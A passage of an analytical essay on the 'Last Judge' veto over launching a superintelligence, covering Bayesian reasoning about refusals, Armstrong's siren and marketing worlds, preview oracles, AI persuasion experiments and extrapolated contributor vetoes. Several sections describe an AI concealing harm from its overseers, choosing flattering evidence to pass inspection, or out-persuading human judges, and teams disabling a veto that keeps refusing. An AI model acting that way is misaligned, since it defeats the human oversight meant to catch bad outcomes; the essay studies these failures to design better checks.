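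A yes from the judge can be much weaker evidence after repeated refusals if all the designs depend on the same approach. Suppose the judge is the same as before, but the team's approach is either sound, so that 40% of its designs are good, or hopeless, so that none are. If these are equally likely at the start, the first design still has a 20% chance of being good, and a 69% chance if the judge passes it. Each refusal makes it more likely that the approach is hopeless. If the judge refuses two designs and passes the third, the third has about a 54% chance of being good. If the judge refuses fifteen and passes the sixteenth, the chance is about 0.5%, so the yes is almost certainly a mistake by the judge.

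This fits Yudkowsky's advice that a team whose first try fails has demanded too little of itself and must rethink its whole strategy. He says that anyone who needs more than three tries is incompetent, even if they save the human species. He wavers about stopping, because carrying on "despite cries of gerrymandering" might be better than giving up and letting humanity perish. But if the approach is hopeless, carrying on doesn't save anyone and only gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, assuming the team hasn't switched off a judge who keeps refusing.

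### Repairing what the judge noticed

The other difference is that designers learn from a refusal, or try to. Suppose the judge isn't in a sealed room and explains what was wrong. The designers repair exactly that and leave everything else alone. Their designs are no better than before, so 20% are still good, but the bad ones no longer have the faults that this judge notices. Suppose half of them now pass, instead of 10%. The share of good designs among those that pass falls to

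0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 31%.

If the first design is ordinary and the designers make such repairs after each refusal, three tries lead to a bad launch about 50% of the time, compared with 18% for independent tries. The judge's ability to detect flaws hasn't changed, but the repairs remove the flaws the judge can detect and leave the others in place.

This gives a second reason for the sealed room, which applies even to programmers who feel no temptation at all. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a theorem about a similar problem in statistics. Analysts often hold back some data to test their conclusions. If they revise a conclusion after each test and use the same data again, they may end up fitting the quirks of those data. Suppose that a conclusion chosen without any feedback has at most a probability β of passing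 by luck. If all the earlier test results can fit into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ different sets of results the analysts could have seen, and so at most 2ᵏ conclusions those results could have led them to. Adding up the risks gives

P(false pass) ≤ 2ᵏ × β.

If β is 0.1%, one earlier yes-or-no answer raises the limit to 0.2%. After ten answers, the limit is over 100% and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem doesn't carry over exactly to a judge's blind spots, because they are not a random sample of data, but a written explanation of a few hundred words could clearly reveal far more about those blind spots than a 0 would.

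Dwork and colleagues also describe a way to make the held-back data last longer. The analyst receives only a single bit of confirmation if a conclusion holds up, and a number with random noise added if it doesn't. The method can answer an enormous number of questions as long as the failures stay within a much smaller limit, because the failures reveal the quirks of the data. Yudkowsky's rule also limits the number of failures, but the sealed room is stricter and gives the designers the least information when they have failed.

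It would be wrong to conclude that designers should never act on what a test tells them. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that a passing design is trustworthy for two reasons, which multiply:

odds of good after a pass = odds of good before × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad).

In the example, the odds that a design is good are 1 to 4 before the judge's verdict. The last factor is 9 with the original judge and only 1.8 after the repairs. A thorough repair might make up for this by producing better designs, but it would have to raise the share of good designs from 20% to about 56% before a pass again meant a 69% chance that the design is good. That might happen if the judge's complaint led the designers to a mistaken assumption behind the whole approach, but it is unlikely if they only remove whatever caused the complaint. The post recommends using a good test to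 find bad ideas and discard them, which is close to what Yudkowsky asks for after a first failure.

The judge approves both designs with no flaws and designs whose flaws it can't see. If the designers revise a rejected design and the judge then approves it, they can't tell whether they removed the flaws or only hid them. Arbital therefore warns against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first one "all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

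## What the judge is shown

A Last Judge has one brain and perhaps a few months to examine a future that might contain billions of people living over thousands of years. The judge could read a summary, explore a simulation with the system as a guide, or question a separate AI that has forecast the outcome. In each case, the judge never sees most of the future, and whoever or whatever selects what the judge does see has a lot of influence over the verdict.

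### Bostrom's preview

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom first raises the idea of a preview when discussing genies. A "genie-with-a-preview" would describe the main likely results of a command and ask for confirmation before carrying it out. He adds that anyone who could build this function into a genie could also build it into a sovereign.

A later chapter lists the choices that designers of a superintelligence must make, such as its goal and its rules for forming beliefs. The last is "ratification", or whether people should review the AI's plans before it acts. Bostrom's example is a sovereign meant to carry out humanity's CEV. Before launching it, the project builds an oracle only to answer questions about what the sovereign would do. The oracle's forecast may lack detail, but it should be better than any that people could produce. Bostrom remarks that if even a superintelligence could predict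 nothing about what the code would do, it would be crazy to run the code.

The oracle then helps the reviewer explore the forecast. It could show pictures of the future and give the number of sentient beings at different times and their average, highest and lowest levels of well-being. It could offer intimate biographies of a few people picked at random, or of imaginary people chosen to be typical. It could also point out features the reviewer hadn't thought to ask about but would consider important.

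A separate oracle has an advantage over a sovereign that previews itself, because a sovereign with a faulty goal may produce a faulty forecast for the same reason. But the project then has to build two superintelligences and make the oracle safe first. Bostrom mentions that an oracle could do harm even while only answering questions. It might simulate people in such detail that the simulations suffer, which he calls "mind crime", or turn more and more of the world into computers to improve its answers. He assumes in his example that the project has avoided both.

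The reviewer also needs some reason to believe the oracle. Bostrom suggests building several with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. There are many ways to be wrong, so oracles that can't communicate should be more likely to agree on the truth than on a particular falsehood. Their agreement is weaker evidence if their designers built the same mistake into all of them. Bostrom adds that even an untrustworthy oracle is useful for questions whose answers are easy to check, such as requests for a mathematical proof, but nobody can check a forecast of the next thousand years this way.

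Bostrom thinks even an accurate preview has drawbacks. Factions that had agreed to CEV might back out once they saw the verdict, and the sponsors of an AI built to do what is morally right might balk at the sacrifices involved. He also thinks people may have reason to prefer a future with some surprises and wildness, which leaves room for unplanned growth. Reviewers who could send back every draft they disliked might end up with a future tailored to their present ideas.

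He thinks it would be prudent on balance to use a preview if one is available. But he would give the reviewer only a simple veto, usable a few times before the project is abandoned. In a note, he refers to Yudkowsky's Last Judge.

### What a summary leaves out

*Superintelligence 15* argues that a preview probably wouldn't reveal the mistakes that matter most. If an AI has human values mostly right, the faults in the future it creates will probably be in the details, and any description short enough for a person to take in must omit nearly all of those. The AI must therefore draw the reviewer's attention to the right details. It can do this if it suspects that people might object to a feature. But if it is wrong about what people value and doesn't know how, it has no reason to mention the feature.

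Wilson worries that extrapolation might remove conscious experience. A system that gave no weight to consciousness would leave this loss out of the summary without trying to conceal it, just as a report on a house leaves out the number of nails.

Random biographies partly solve this problem, because nobody has to know beforehand which details matter. Suppose a judge reads ten a day for a year, or 3,650, drawn from a population of ten billion. If one life in 1,000 is wretched, the chance of missing every such life is 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 2.6%. If one life in a million is wretched, the judge has only about a 0.4% chance of finding one, although 10,000 people live that way. Random sampling can detect widespread misery if it is recorded in the biographies. It will usually miss rare horrors, and it won't reveal a fault that all the lives share but that is missing from the biographies.

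The sample also has to be random. If only 1% of those ten billion people are happy, there are still 100 million happy lives to choose from. A forecaster could make a miserable future look like a paradise by picking the 3,650 most appealing, without saying anything false about them. It might do this without intending to mislead, if its designers had trained it to give descriptions that reviewers find satisfying.

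### Siren worlds

In his 2014 post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong explained how a future could pass a careful inspection and still be terrible. He begins with an evil superintelligence that has concealed its intentions. Its makers allow it only to design possible futures, each with a plan for bringing it about. If they approve a design, the plan goes ahead exactly as described. The AI must be honest throughout, so it can do harm only by choosing which futures to propose.

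The AI therefore designs a "siren world", which seems irresistibly attractive but conceals something hideous. If some crude trick works on human brains, such as a series of colored flashes, the AI fills the world with it. But Armstrong can imagine himself falling for a subtler approach. At first the world looks complicated, wrong and scary, with a hint of something intriguing. As he looks closer, he begins to see patterns that confirm his half-formed ideas about what makes a life worthwhile. Whenever he has a doubt, further study resolves it. But all the suffering is at a level of complexity that no human mind will ever reach.

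This is a problem for anyone who accepts the lesson of the America in 1800 example. A broad-minded judge expects a good future to be shocking at first and to make sense after patient study, but a siren world could give the judge the same experience.

Armstrong uses the term "inspection criteria" for everything a judge uses to examine and rate a future. These include the judge's values, how the judge follows up first impressions, the measures used to summarize data, and any clever plans for finding out what is really going on. Even elaborate criteria will be much simpler than a whole future universe, so the AI can satisfy them and still have enormous freedom in choosing the rest of the future.

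A little counting shows how much room there is. If an inspection gives the judge at most k bits of information, there are only 2ᵏ different impressions the judge can come away with. If it takes N bits to describe a world completely, there are 2ᴺ possible worlds, so on average

worlds per impression = 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

For a whole future, N is vastly larger than k. The judge has to give the same verdict on all worlds that leave the same impression, however much they differ in value. This doesn't prove that a terrible world could produce every favorable impression, since some may be very hard to produce without making people's lives good. Thousands of random biographies, for example, are harder to fake than one summary. But to get a terrible world approved, the AI needs only one passing impression that such a world could produce.

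### Marketing worlds

Armstrong then removes the evil AI from the argument. If that AI could design a siren world, such a world is a possible future, and a search through all possible futures would eventually find it. The judge would be just as likely to be fooled by it, even though nobody had designed it to deceive.

There may be far more good worlds than siren worlds, because a siren world needs a vast apparatus to hide its suffering. Armstrong accepts this but sees another danger. If the search ranks worlds by how well they meet the inspection criteria, it will select the world that looks best to the inspector, which he calls a "marketing world".

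In his example, one superintelligence looks after people who are happy on their own, and doesn't compel them to do anything. Another has puppets that it can make appear to feel anything, and an outside observer can't tell that it controls them. The observer rates both worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know. The puppeteer can get a higher score because it can choose every movement of every puppet to raise the score, while happy people have other things to do and wouldn't spend their time showing a possible observer that they were happy.

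Unlike a siren world, which contains concealed evil, a marketing world requires neither concealed evil nor ill will. It may have plenty of everything the inspector looks for but lack things the inspector can't check, such as real feelings, because they added nothing to the score. Armstrong describes this as a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

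Adding layers of inspection doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a project filters worlds by a summary, then by a more thorough automated check, and finally lets a person look briefly at the result. The search will favor worlds that pass both filters and tempt the person to approve them. Together, the three layers are a longer set of criteria, but still much simpler than a world.

They can still be useful if there are few candidates. Suppose each layer mistakenly passes one bad world in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Then only one bad world in 1,000 will get past all three. If 100 bad worlds turn up by chance, the layers have a 90% chance of stopping them all. But if the search covers a trillion bad worlds, about a billion will get through, and the search will rank those by how impressive they are.

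One commenter thought the puppets might be easy to expose, because the inspectors see a design for a world and not the world. If the design had to be in an open format, people or other AIs could study it and determine what its inhabitants really were. This would help if the design showed that the puppets were being controlled, but it would help less if nobody knew which features of a design make an inhabitant conscious.

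The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose proposal for defining an AI's goal partly inspired the post, asked in a comment why anyone would make the search more powerful than the evaluation. He said his proposal used exhaustive searches only to find formal descriptions of physics and human brains, never to look for good worlds. Strengthening the evaluator is a possible remedy, since it would leave less room for deception. But an unaided human judge would be far weaker than any superintelligence searching for futures.

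### Searching less

Armstrong prefers to weaken the search. Siren and marketing worlds come top because their scores are extreme, but he expects ordinary acceptable worlds to greatly outnumber them. He first suggested choosing at random among all worlds people would judge acceptable. He also suggested picking the best of a limited random sample, but agreed with a commenter called Lumifer that it would be better to look through worlds in turn and take the first acceptable one.

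In the discussion, he illustrated the problem of sample size with made-up proportions. One world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable, and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. If the search always picks the top-ranked world, the result depends on how many worlds it examines:

| Worlds examined | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 0.1 | 10⁻²¹ | Nothing acceptable |
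| 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | 10⁻¹⁹ | An acceptable world |
| 10¹²¹ | 10²¹ | 10 | A siren or marketing world |

Every row uses the same inspection criteria, and only the amount of searching changes. With Lumifer's rule, the size of the search no longer matters, because the first world to pass has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being a siren or marketing world whenever it turns up.

The drawback is that people would get a merely acceptable world, perhaps for billions of years, even if much better futures were possible. They would also have to set the standard sensibly, because if they accepted only worlds that seemed almost perfect, the first to pass might well be a marketing world.

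Armstrong's other suggestion is to search only futures that depend on a small number of real decisions. If people face 25 yes-or-no choices, such as which of 25 very different AIs to switch on together, there are

2²⁵ = 33,554,432

possible outcomes. He thinks so few worlds are unlikely to include a marketing world. They are also much more likely to include an acceptable one than 33 million random worlds would be, because people have picked choices that they believe are important. The cost is that every future outside those 33 million is lost, including perhaps all the best ones.

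Whether 33 million is a small number depends on how rare siren worlds are. Another commenter compared generating possible futures to pressing a button that pays money but has a one in five million chance of killing the presser. If one in five million worlds were a siren world, and they turned up at random, a search of 33 million worlds would find about seven on average and would have only a 0.1% chance of finding none. A search of 1,000 worlds would have a 99.98% chance of finding none, but it might not find anything good either. The commenter concluded that it may be best to generate a finite number of worlds without restricting them to the 25 choices.

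Armstrong also requires that none of the 25 AIs be trying to satisfy the inspection criteria, a condition he calls absolutely crucial. If one is, keeping the search small offers little protection, because that AI will already have done a much larger search of its own.

### How rare the bad worlds are

Several commenters doubted that the highest-ranked world would be worse than an average acceptable one. One defined A as how good a world really is and B as how well it scores. If A and B are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, choosing the highest B is no worse on average than choosing at random. It should be a little better, since people designed B to approximate A.

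Armstrong's argument holds only if the things that raise the score come at the expense of other things people want. He said that a world with as many bananas as possible would probably have no apples. Another commenter doubted that this was typical, because good things often go together. For example, a world with a low rate of abortion might well have fewer unwanted pregnancies and less poverty and sexism.

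Both could be right, depending on how far the search goes. For example, a world might have 100 fields and a real value equal to the number of banana fields multiplied by the number of apple fields, while an inspector counts only the banana fields. With 10 banana fields and 90 apple fields, the value is 900. It rises to 2,500 with 50 of each, so the inspector's score is a good guide up to that point. With 100 banana fields, the score is at its maximum and the value is 0. Good things may go together in the societies people know, but that is weak evidence about the extremes, which a superintelligence could search.

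A more basic doubt was whether anyone could search through possible universes at all. No computer could simulate them one by one, and a commenter didn't see how to be seduced by "a siren that can't sing to me". But a designer could end up with a marketing world without examining 10¹²¹ worlds. As another comment pointed out, people are likely to build an AI that finds worlds they would rate highly, which amounts to programming it to design a marketing world. The AI would put far too much effort into making the world look good, without intending to hide anything.

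The most worrying comment for a Last Judge was about AIs whose makers almost got the goal right. These AIs may produce futures that look like siren or marketing worlds. Such futures may outnumber the truly good ones, because it is easier to get a goal slightly wrong than exactly right. If so, taking the first acceptable world would not protect against them.

The judge faces this kind of situation. Programmers attempting CEV aim at what people want and may narrowly miss, so the future they produce is not a random sample from all possible worlds. Armstrong, replying to the commenter who couldn't hear the siren, mentioned the case in which an AI simulates the consequences of its choice and people glance at the result and approve or refuse. He considered that less a search problem than the original siren problem.

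In one respect, though, Yudkowsky's procedure follows Armstrong's advice. The judge accepts the first future that passes, out of about three, instead of ranking them. Three futures are far too few for the search to produce a marketing world. Any serious selection for appearance would have to happen earlier, either because programmers adjusted the design with the verdict in mind or because the system planned around the judge.

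The inspection itself can also be dangerous. In one commenter's example, the judge sees a picture of a random spot on the future Earth, which happens to show a billboard with a persuasive argument for building a paperclip maximizer and instructions for doing so. The judge follows the instructions. This could happen even if the inspection was about something as trivial as which shoe to lace first.

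### How well people resist persuasion

Arguments about siren worlds assume that a machine could lead a careful person to the wrong conclusion. Today's AI systems can't show anyone the far future, but researchers have measured how well these systems change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

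| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. Because a judge must answer yes or no, it also matters how many people changed sides. Among participants who had begun by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

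In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it supplies. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

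That last result is probably the most relevant to judging a forecast, because a judge also has to notice when a fluent stream of details is wrong. The other evidence is less direct, since changing someone's opinion about a policy isn't the same as deceiving them, and someone persuaded by a good argument may be right to change their mind. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A Last Judge would know it was a machine, and could take months and consult experts. But the judge would face a system far more capable than these models, with no opponent to argue the other side unless the project supplied one.

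The experiments suggest two precautions. The first is to slow the system down. At the restricted speed, a judge who read for ten hours a day would still get through almost eight million words in a year, so the judge would lose little information. But the limit only made the AI as persuasive as the best human persuaders, who were quite persuasive, and a superintelligence might not need to produce a lot of text to persuade.

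The second is to make the judge wait before answering. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A delay could let the judge have second thoughts before approving a launch that can't be undone. But it might not improve the decision, because the judge could also forget a sound reason for saying yes or no while waiting.

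## Extrapolated people as judges

A living judge may miss what matters in a forecast or fall for a persuasive one, so the AI could extrapolate the judge instead. It would work out how certain people would vote on the launch if they knew everything it knew and had as long as they needed to think, and their vote would decide whether the AI started. Such judges could understand the future they were voting on, but the programmers might get the calculation that produces their verdict wrong.

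### The donors' veto

Each improvement from extrapolation would supply something a living judge lacks. A judge with the AI's knowledge could find the one wretched life in a million instead of sampling a few thousand biographies. With more time for arguments, someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, in Arbital's example, might change their mind after hearing what revenge does to civilizations in the long run. More time might also let a judge follow the case for the super-infants to its end. To illustrate self-knowledge, Arbital imagines someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of pure goodness. They might drop the idea if they saw a printout of their emotions, which would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes. An American of 1800 who recoiled from interracial marriage might make a similar discovery.

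An extrapolated judge would also make the sealed room unnecessary. No living person would have to look at the future, so nobody could describe it to the programmers or be tempted to alter it.

Yudkowsky suggested judges of this kind in a December 2010 open thread on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter had found it scary that he wanted to run CEV on the whole of humanity, and saw no good reason to be confident of surviving it. Yudkowsky replied that he had been "looking favorably" on a binary veto over the whole process. The combined extrapolated volition of the Singularity Institute's donors would hold the veto, but would have no control over details. A reply in the thread added that it could be used only once.

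He would weight the donors by the percentage of their income they had given, or by some other measure of effort. Someone who gave $3,000 out of $30,000 would then count ten times as much as someone who gave $50,000 out of $5 million. A commenter asked whether this might lead people to lower their incomes, since that would also raise the percentage. Another thought lowering one's income would make sense only in jobs that offer valuable perks in place of salary.

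Yudkowsky mentioned this veto as an addition to the living Last Judge. He also saw that CEV would need a further amendment to stop it from aiming for a future that only barely avoided the donors' veto.

### A majority of slaveholders

Arbital's later version of the veto addresses what it calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of humanity, fully informed and after long reflection, would choose a world in which they had rights themselves but could legally own artificial people as slaves. The people who built, funded or tolerated the project belong to the other 10%, and after the same reflection they would still find that world abhorrent. In this scenario the extrapolation is correct, and any reasonable procedure would give the same answer, because most people really would want that world.

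CEV usually gives a determined minority some protection. According to Arbital, a small number of people who care strongly about animals could probably prevent cruelty to them, because most people wouldn't gain much from it. If 90 people in a group of 100 each gain 1 unit from some cruelty and the other 10 each lose 15, the total loss of 150 exceeds the total gain of 90, so the minority prevails. But if each of the 90 gains 2 units from being a slaveholder, the total gain is 180 and the minority loses.

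The usual reasons for sharing control with everyone also fail here. Fairness to the 90% must be weighed against fairness to the slaves. The contributors wouldn't betray their supporters by refusing to share control, since by assumption the 90% never supported the project. Sharing control also wouldn't mean deferring to a wiser process, because even after reflection the contributors don't consider this one wiser. Arbital still opposes letting the contributors take over the world, or letting them peek at the result and expose themselves to temptation.

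The fear arose in an argument about who should have a say. A commenter on the Arbital article objected that equal weight for every living person would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter asked why, if the purpose was to avoid conflict, each individual shouldn't get enough influence to have no reason to defect. The person who replied cited the newly added section on selfish bastards but doubted that it would satisfy the commenter. A veto gives contributors something extra, though much less than influence in proportion to their power.

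### Two votes and a fallback

The procedure in Arbital has five steps:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out what they would agree on.
2. It extrapolates the contributors alone, and they vote yes or no on the result. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out whatever in them would use unchecked power without caring about others.
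4. The contributors vote on this fallback, and if they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
5. If they vote no again, the AI shuts down safely. The programmers then rethink the project or follow a course they had agreed on beforehand.

The contributors' votes have different weights, as the donors' did in 2010. Arbital suggests basing the weights on some mix of how much each person did, how much they could reasonably have expected to accomplish, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. In steps 1 and 3 the AI also deletes any concern the extrapolated people have about the coming check.

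The contributors must not vote strategically either. Suppose, for illustration, that they would rate the first future at 60 out of 100 and the fallback at 80, and would consider anything below 10 too horrible to allow. If they could compare the two, they would veto the first future to get the fallback, using the veto to steer the outcome. The AI therefore removes from their deliberations any thought that the fallback, or a fresh start after a shutdown, might be better. They consider only whether the future in front of them is too horrible, and at 60 it passes.

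These rules leave the contributors very little power. Their votes can lead to the first future, the fallback or a shutdown. A choice among three outcomes carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, the same as Yudkowsky's three tries.

The fallback needs a justification, because it takes influence away from people who may have done nothing wrong. Arbital offers one that it compares to poetic justice. In its example, Alice, who didn't contribute, demands that the project altruistically include the version of her that would act against everyone else if it had the power. The project answers that it will try this first, but will leave that version out if the result is bad enough. Alice can't consistently complain, because either the powerful may do as they like, in which case the project may exclude her, or they may not, in which case the excluded part of her was in the wrong. Arbital similarly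 argues that fairness doesn't require running the fallback if the contributors would hate it, because they need not let others use the contributors' own power against them.

This is a good answer to Alice, but it may not exclude the slaveholders, who respect one another's rights and are cruel only to artificial people. Step 3 removes them only if "others" includes artificial people, which is the point the majority and the contributors disagree about. If the programmers wrongly exclude artificial people, the fallback will permit slavery too, and the second vote will have to stop it.

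Nobody checks the contributors. If they are selfish, they may approve a cruel future, but the AI would have carried out that future if there were no veto. They can do new harm only by refusing a good future, which they might do twice.

A more serious limitation is that the contributor veto, which protects against bad people, does little to protect against bad extrapolation. If the program reads everyone's wishes from something irrelevant, such as the leaves of a potted plant, it will read the contributors' wishes the same way, and their vote won't reflect what any of them wants.

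### Builders who trust, remove or disable the veto

Thomas Cederborg studies which goals would be safe to give a sovereign AI. In his November 2023 post *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, he argues that no scheme for giving an extrapolated person an off switch makes it less urgent to find out whether the AI's goal is good.

Programmers may implement the veto badly, so that it approves a future it should have refused. If they wouldn't have launched the AI without the veto, their confidence in the veto has caused the disaster. Other builders may leave the veto out. The people who discover how to give an AI a goal may not be the ones who decide which goal it gets. Reckless people may see no need for a check if nobody can find a flaw in their goal and they consider it objectively correct.

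Sensible people might also disable a veto that keeps refusing. Say a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a bug makes its veto refuse everything, and expects a working veto to refuse one of its designs in five. After three refusals in a row, the team should conclude that

P(bug) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³) ≈ 93%.

If a rival is about to launch an AI with a goal known to be terrible, bypassing the veto may look like a reasonable risk, partly because the team has assumed that its designs fail independently. If the team also allows a 10% chance that the designs all share a hidden fault, which would make a working veto refuse them every time, the probability of a bug in the veto falls to about 51%. Cederborg thinks that a team that had studied its goals well enough to see that they were all bad might still have no good options. But it could at least look for another way to stop the rival, even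 one that has serious drawbacks or is unlikely to work.

### A fault that went unnoticed for years

Cederborg had already found a fault of this kind in a version of CEV that borrows Bostrom's idea of a parliament. In Bostrom's parliament, delegates for different moral theories bargain with one another. In the CEV version, each delegate represents a person. The delegates know that if they fail to agree, the AI will in effect pick one of them at random and do what that delegate wants. This gives minorities some bargaining power, because even a large majority could lose the draw.

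It gives the most power to people who want to hurt others. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed and gave an example. Let 1% of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and let hell be 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If bargaining fails, an ordinary person can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources of the future in return for not creating hell, and the others have no reason to refuse. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

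Cederborg points out on his forum page, ThomasCederborg, that nobody noticed the problem for more than a decade, which supports his view that a goal can have a disastrous fault that intelligent people overlook. But a working contributor veto might well have caught it. Extrapolated contributors would see that a hateful minority had captured the future, and could vote no. The fallback would then remove the people responsible, who are a very clear case of using power without caring for others. Cederborg's two constructed cases show how an extrapolated judge might fail to vote no.

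### The thing that would not overrule humans

In Cederborg's first case, the designers give the veto to the extrapolated version of a volunteer called Steve. Because they have made a false assumption about what kind of thing a human mind is, their procedure starts from something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but differs from Steve in an important way. Extrapolation makes it highly intelligent, and Cederborg calls the result an "Extrapolated Thing".

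The thing understands everything that has happened. It knows that the AI's goal comes from a misunderstanding and would lead to a terrible future, perhaps one in which hateful fanatics control the parliament. It also knows that it does not itself come from a human being, which makes it deeply uncomfortable with overruling anything that humans have started. That discomfort outweighs its dislike of the goal, so it approves the launch. Steve would not have felt this way, and the AI he helped to launch may now use enormous resources to hurt him.

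Giving Steve a second veto wouldn't help. If he had understood what was wrong with the goal or with the extrapolation, he wouldn't have joined the project. The AI won't object either, because its goal comes from the faulty definitions. The designers' misunderstanding isn't sufficient grounds for refusal, because any procedure that ordinary people design will depend on some misunderstandings. Refusing for that reason alone would mean refusing everything.

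The case is contrived, and a simple test would expose this particular judge. The designers could show it a plan to turn the world into paperclips, which it would approve because it approves whatever humans have started. A judge with a milder reluctance to interfere would be harder to catch, because the designers can test only with futures they already know to be bad. It could reject extinction, and so pass the paperclip test, but still approve a subtly bad goal.

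### Dave

In the second case, the designers take the precaution of requiring the extrapolated person to approve of the procedure that produced them. If extrapolation turned Steve into someone who objected to the procedure, that person would seem to represent him poorly.

Dave is a possible result of extrapolating Steve. He approves of a procedure if and only if it produces him, so the precaution of requiring the result to approve of the procedure greatly favors minds like his. A wiser version of Steve might notice this and reject any procedure that gives Dave such an advantage. But that version of Steve could not then be the procedure's result, because he disapproves of it.

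| Possible result of extrapolating Steve | View of the procedure | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A Steve who sees that it favors Dave | Rejects it | No |
| A Steve who does not understand the problem | Accepts it | Yes |
| Dave | Accepts it because it produced him | Yes |

Steve may thus end up represented by Dave precisely because, on reflection, he would object to Dave. Or he may be represented by a version of himself who never learned enough about extrapolation to see the problem. Nobody is left to object, because the living Steve doesn't understand the issue, Dave is happy with the result, and the AI takes its goal from the procedure. Asking what a properly extrapolated Steve would say is circular, since people disagree about what counts as proper extrapolation.

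Like an initial dynamic that ends up recommending itself, Dave shows how little self-approval proves.

The requirement could replace Steve with Dave if the procedure searches through many possible results for one that approves. If the procedure instead adds facts, arguments and self-knowledge to Steve step by step and has only one possible result, the requirement can't swap that result for Dave. Designers could reduce the danger by running the procedure without the requirement and applying it afterwards as a check. If the extrapolated Steve then disapproved of how he had come about, the launch would stop and the designers would learn of his objection, whereas a search would discard it and keep looking for a result that approves.

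### When the goal and the judge share a mistake

An extrapolated judge may share a false assumption with the AI's goal, since both come from extrapolating people. Cederborg points out that using two different extrapolation procedures doesn't prevent this, because both may rest on the same unexamined assumption. A judge who came to understand the assumption might still refuse the launch. But that judge would probably also disapprove of the procedure that produced them, so requiring judges to approve of that procedure would select those who don't understand the problem.

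A limit on how far to extrapolate could have the same effect. Extrapolating Steve until he understands a difficult fault might change his outlook so much that the living Steve could not understand the extrapolated Steve. Designers would then have a good reason to stop earlier, but they might stop just before he learned what he needed to know.

The effect of a shared mistake can be large. Let the goal be faulty with probability f, let the judge share a fraction s of the possible faults and miss all of those, and let the judge miss other faults with probability m. Then

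P(approved and faulty) = f × [s + (1 − s) × m].

Suppose the goal has a 10% chance of being faulty (f) and the judge misses 5% of the faults it doesn't share (m). If the judge shares none of the faults, a faulty goal gets through 0.5% of the time. If it shares half of them, and so misses them, the figure rises to about 5.3%. Cutting m to 1% then lowers the figure only to about 5.1%, while cutting the shared faults from a half to a tenth, with m still at 5%, lowers it to about 1.5%. Making the judge different would therefore help more than making it cleverer.

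Some faults in the way an AI combines people's wishes would affect the contributors' vote as well, while others would not. Cederborg examines several in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, published in January 2025. One rule rescales everyone's utility function so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how widely the values are spread, and then adds them up. Bob considers exactly one outcome acceptable and all the others equally bad. With N possible outcomes, rescaling makes the gap between his best outcome and the rest

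N / √(N − 1),

or about √N when N is large. For someone who considers half of the outcomes good and half bad, the gap is always 2. With 10²² outcomes, Bob's gap is about 10¹¹, so he can outvote 50 billion such people. But a vote on the launch has only two options. When N is 2, Bob's gap is also 2 and he has no advantage. Even if the contributors combined their votes under this rule, they would not give Bob the power over the verdict that he had over the goal.

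Another fault would affect both the AI and the extrapolated people judging it. Cederborg imagines a majority of 51% who agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Many voting rules choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote, and an AI that followed such a rule would hurt the 49%. In ordinary politics, the majority would hesitate because persecution might lead to civil war, but a superintelligence could carry it out without risk. If the contributors decided by bare majority and 51% of them, by weight, felt the same way, they would approve the persecution.

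Such rules are hard to repair without creating new faults. Settling votes partly by chance would make the 51% back down, but it would also restore the bargaining power of people who want to create hell. Removing the element of chance would return power to the majority. Allowing only changes that make nobody worse off would take away the bargaining power of people who want to create hell, but it would leave the AI with no options, because among billions of people every possible action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off.

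### Seatbelts and brakes

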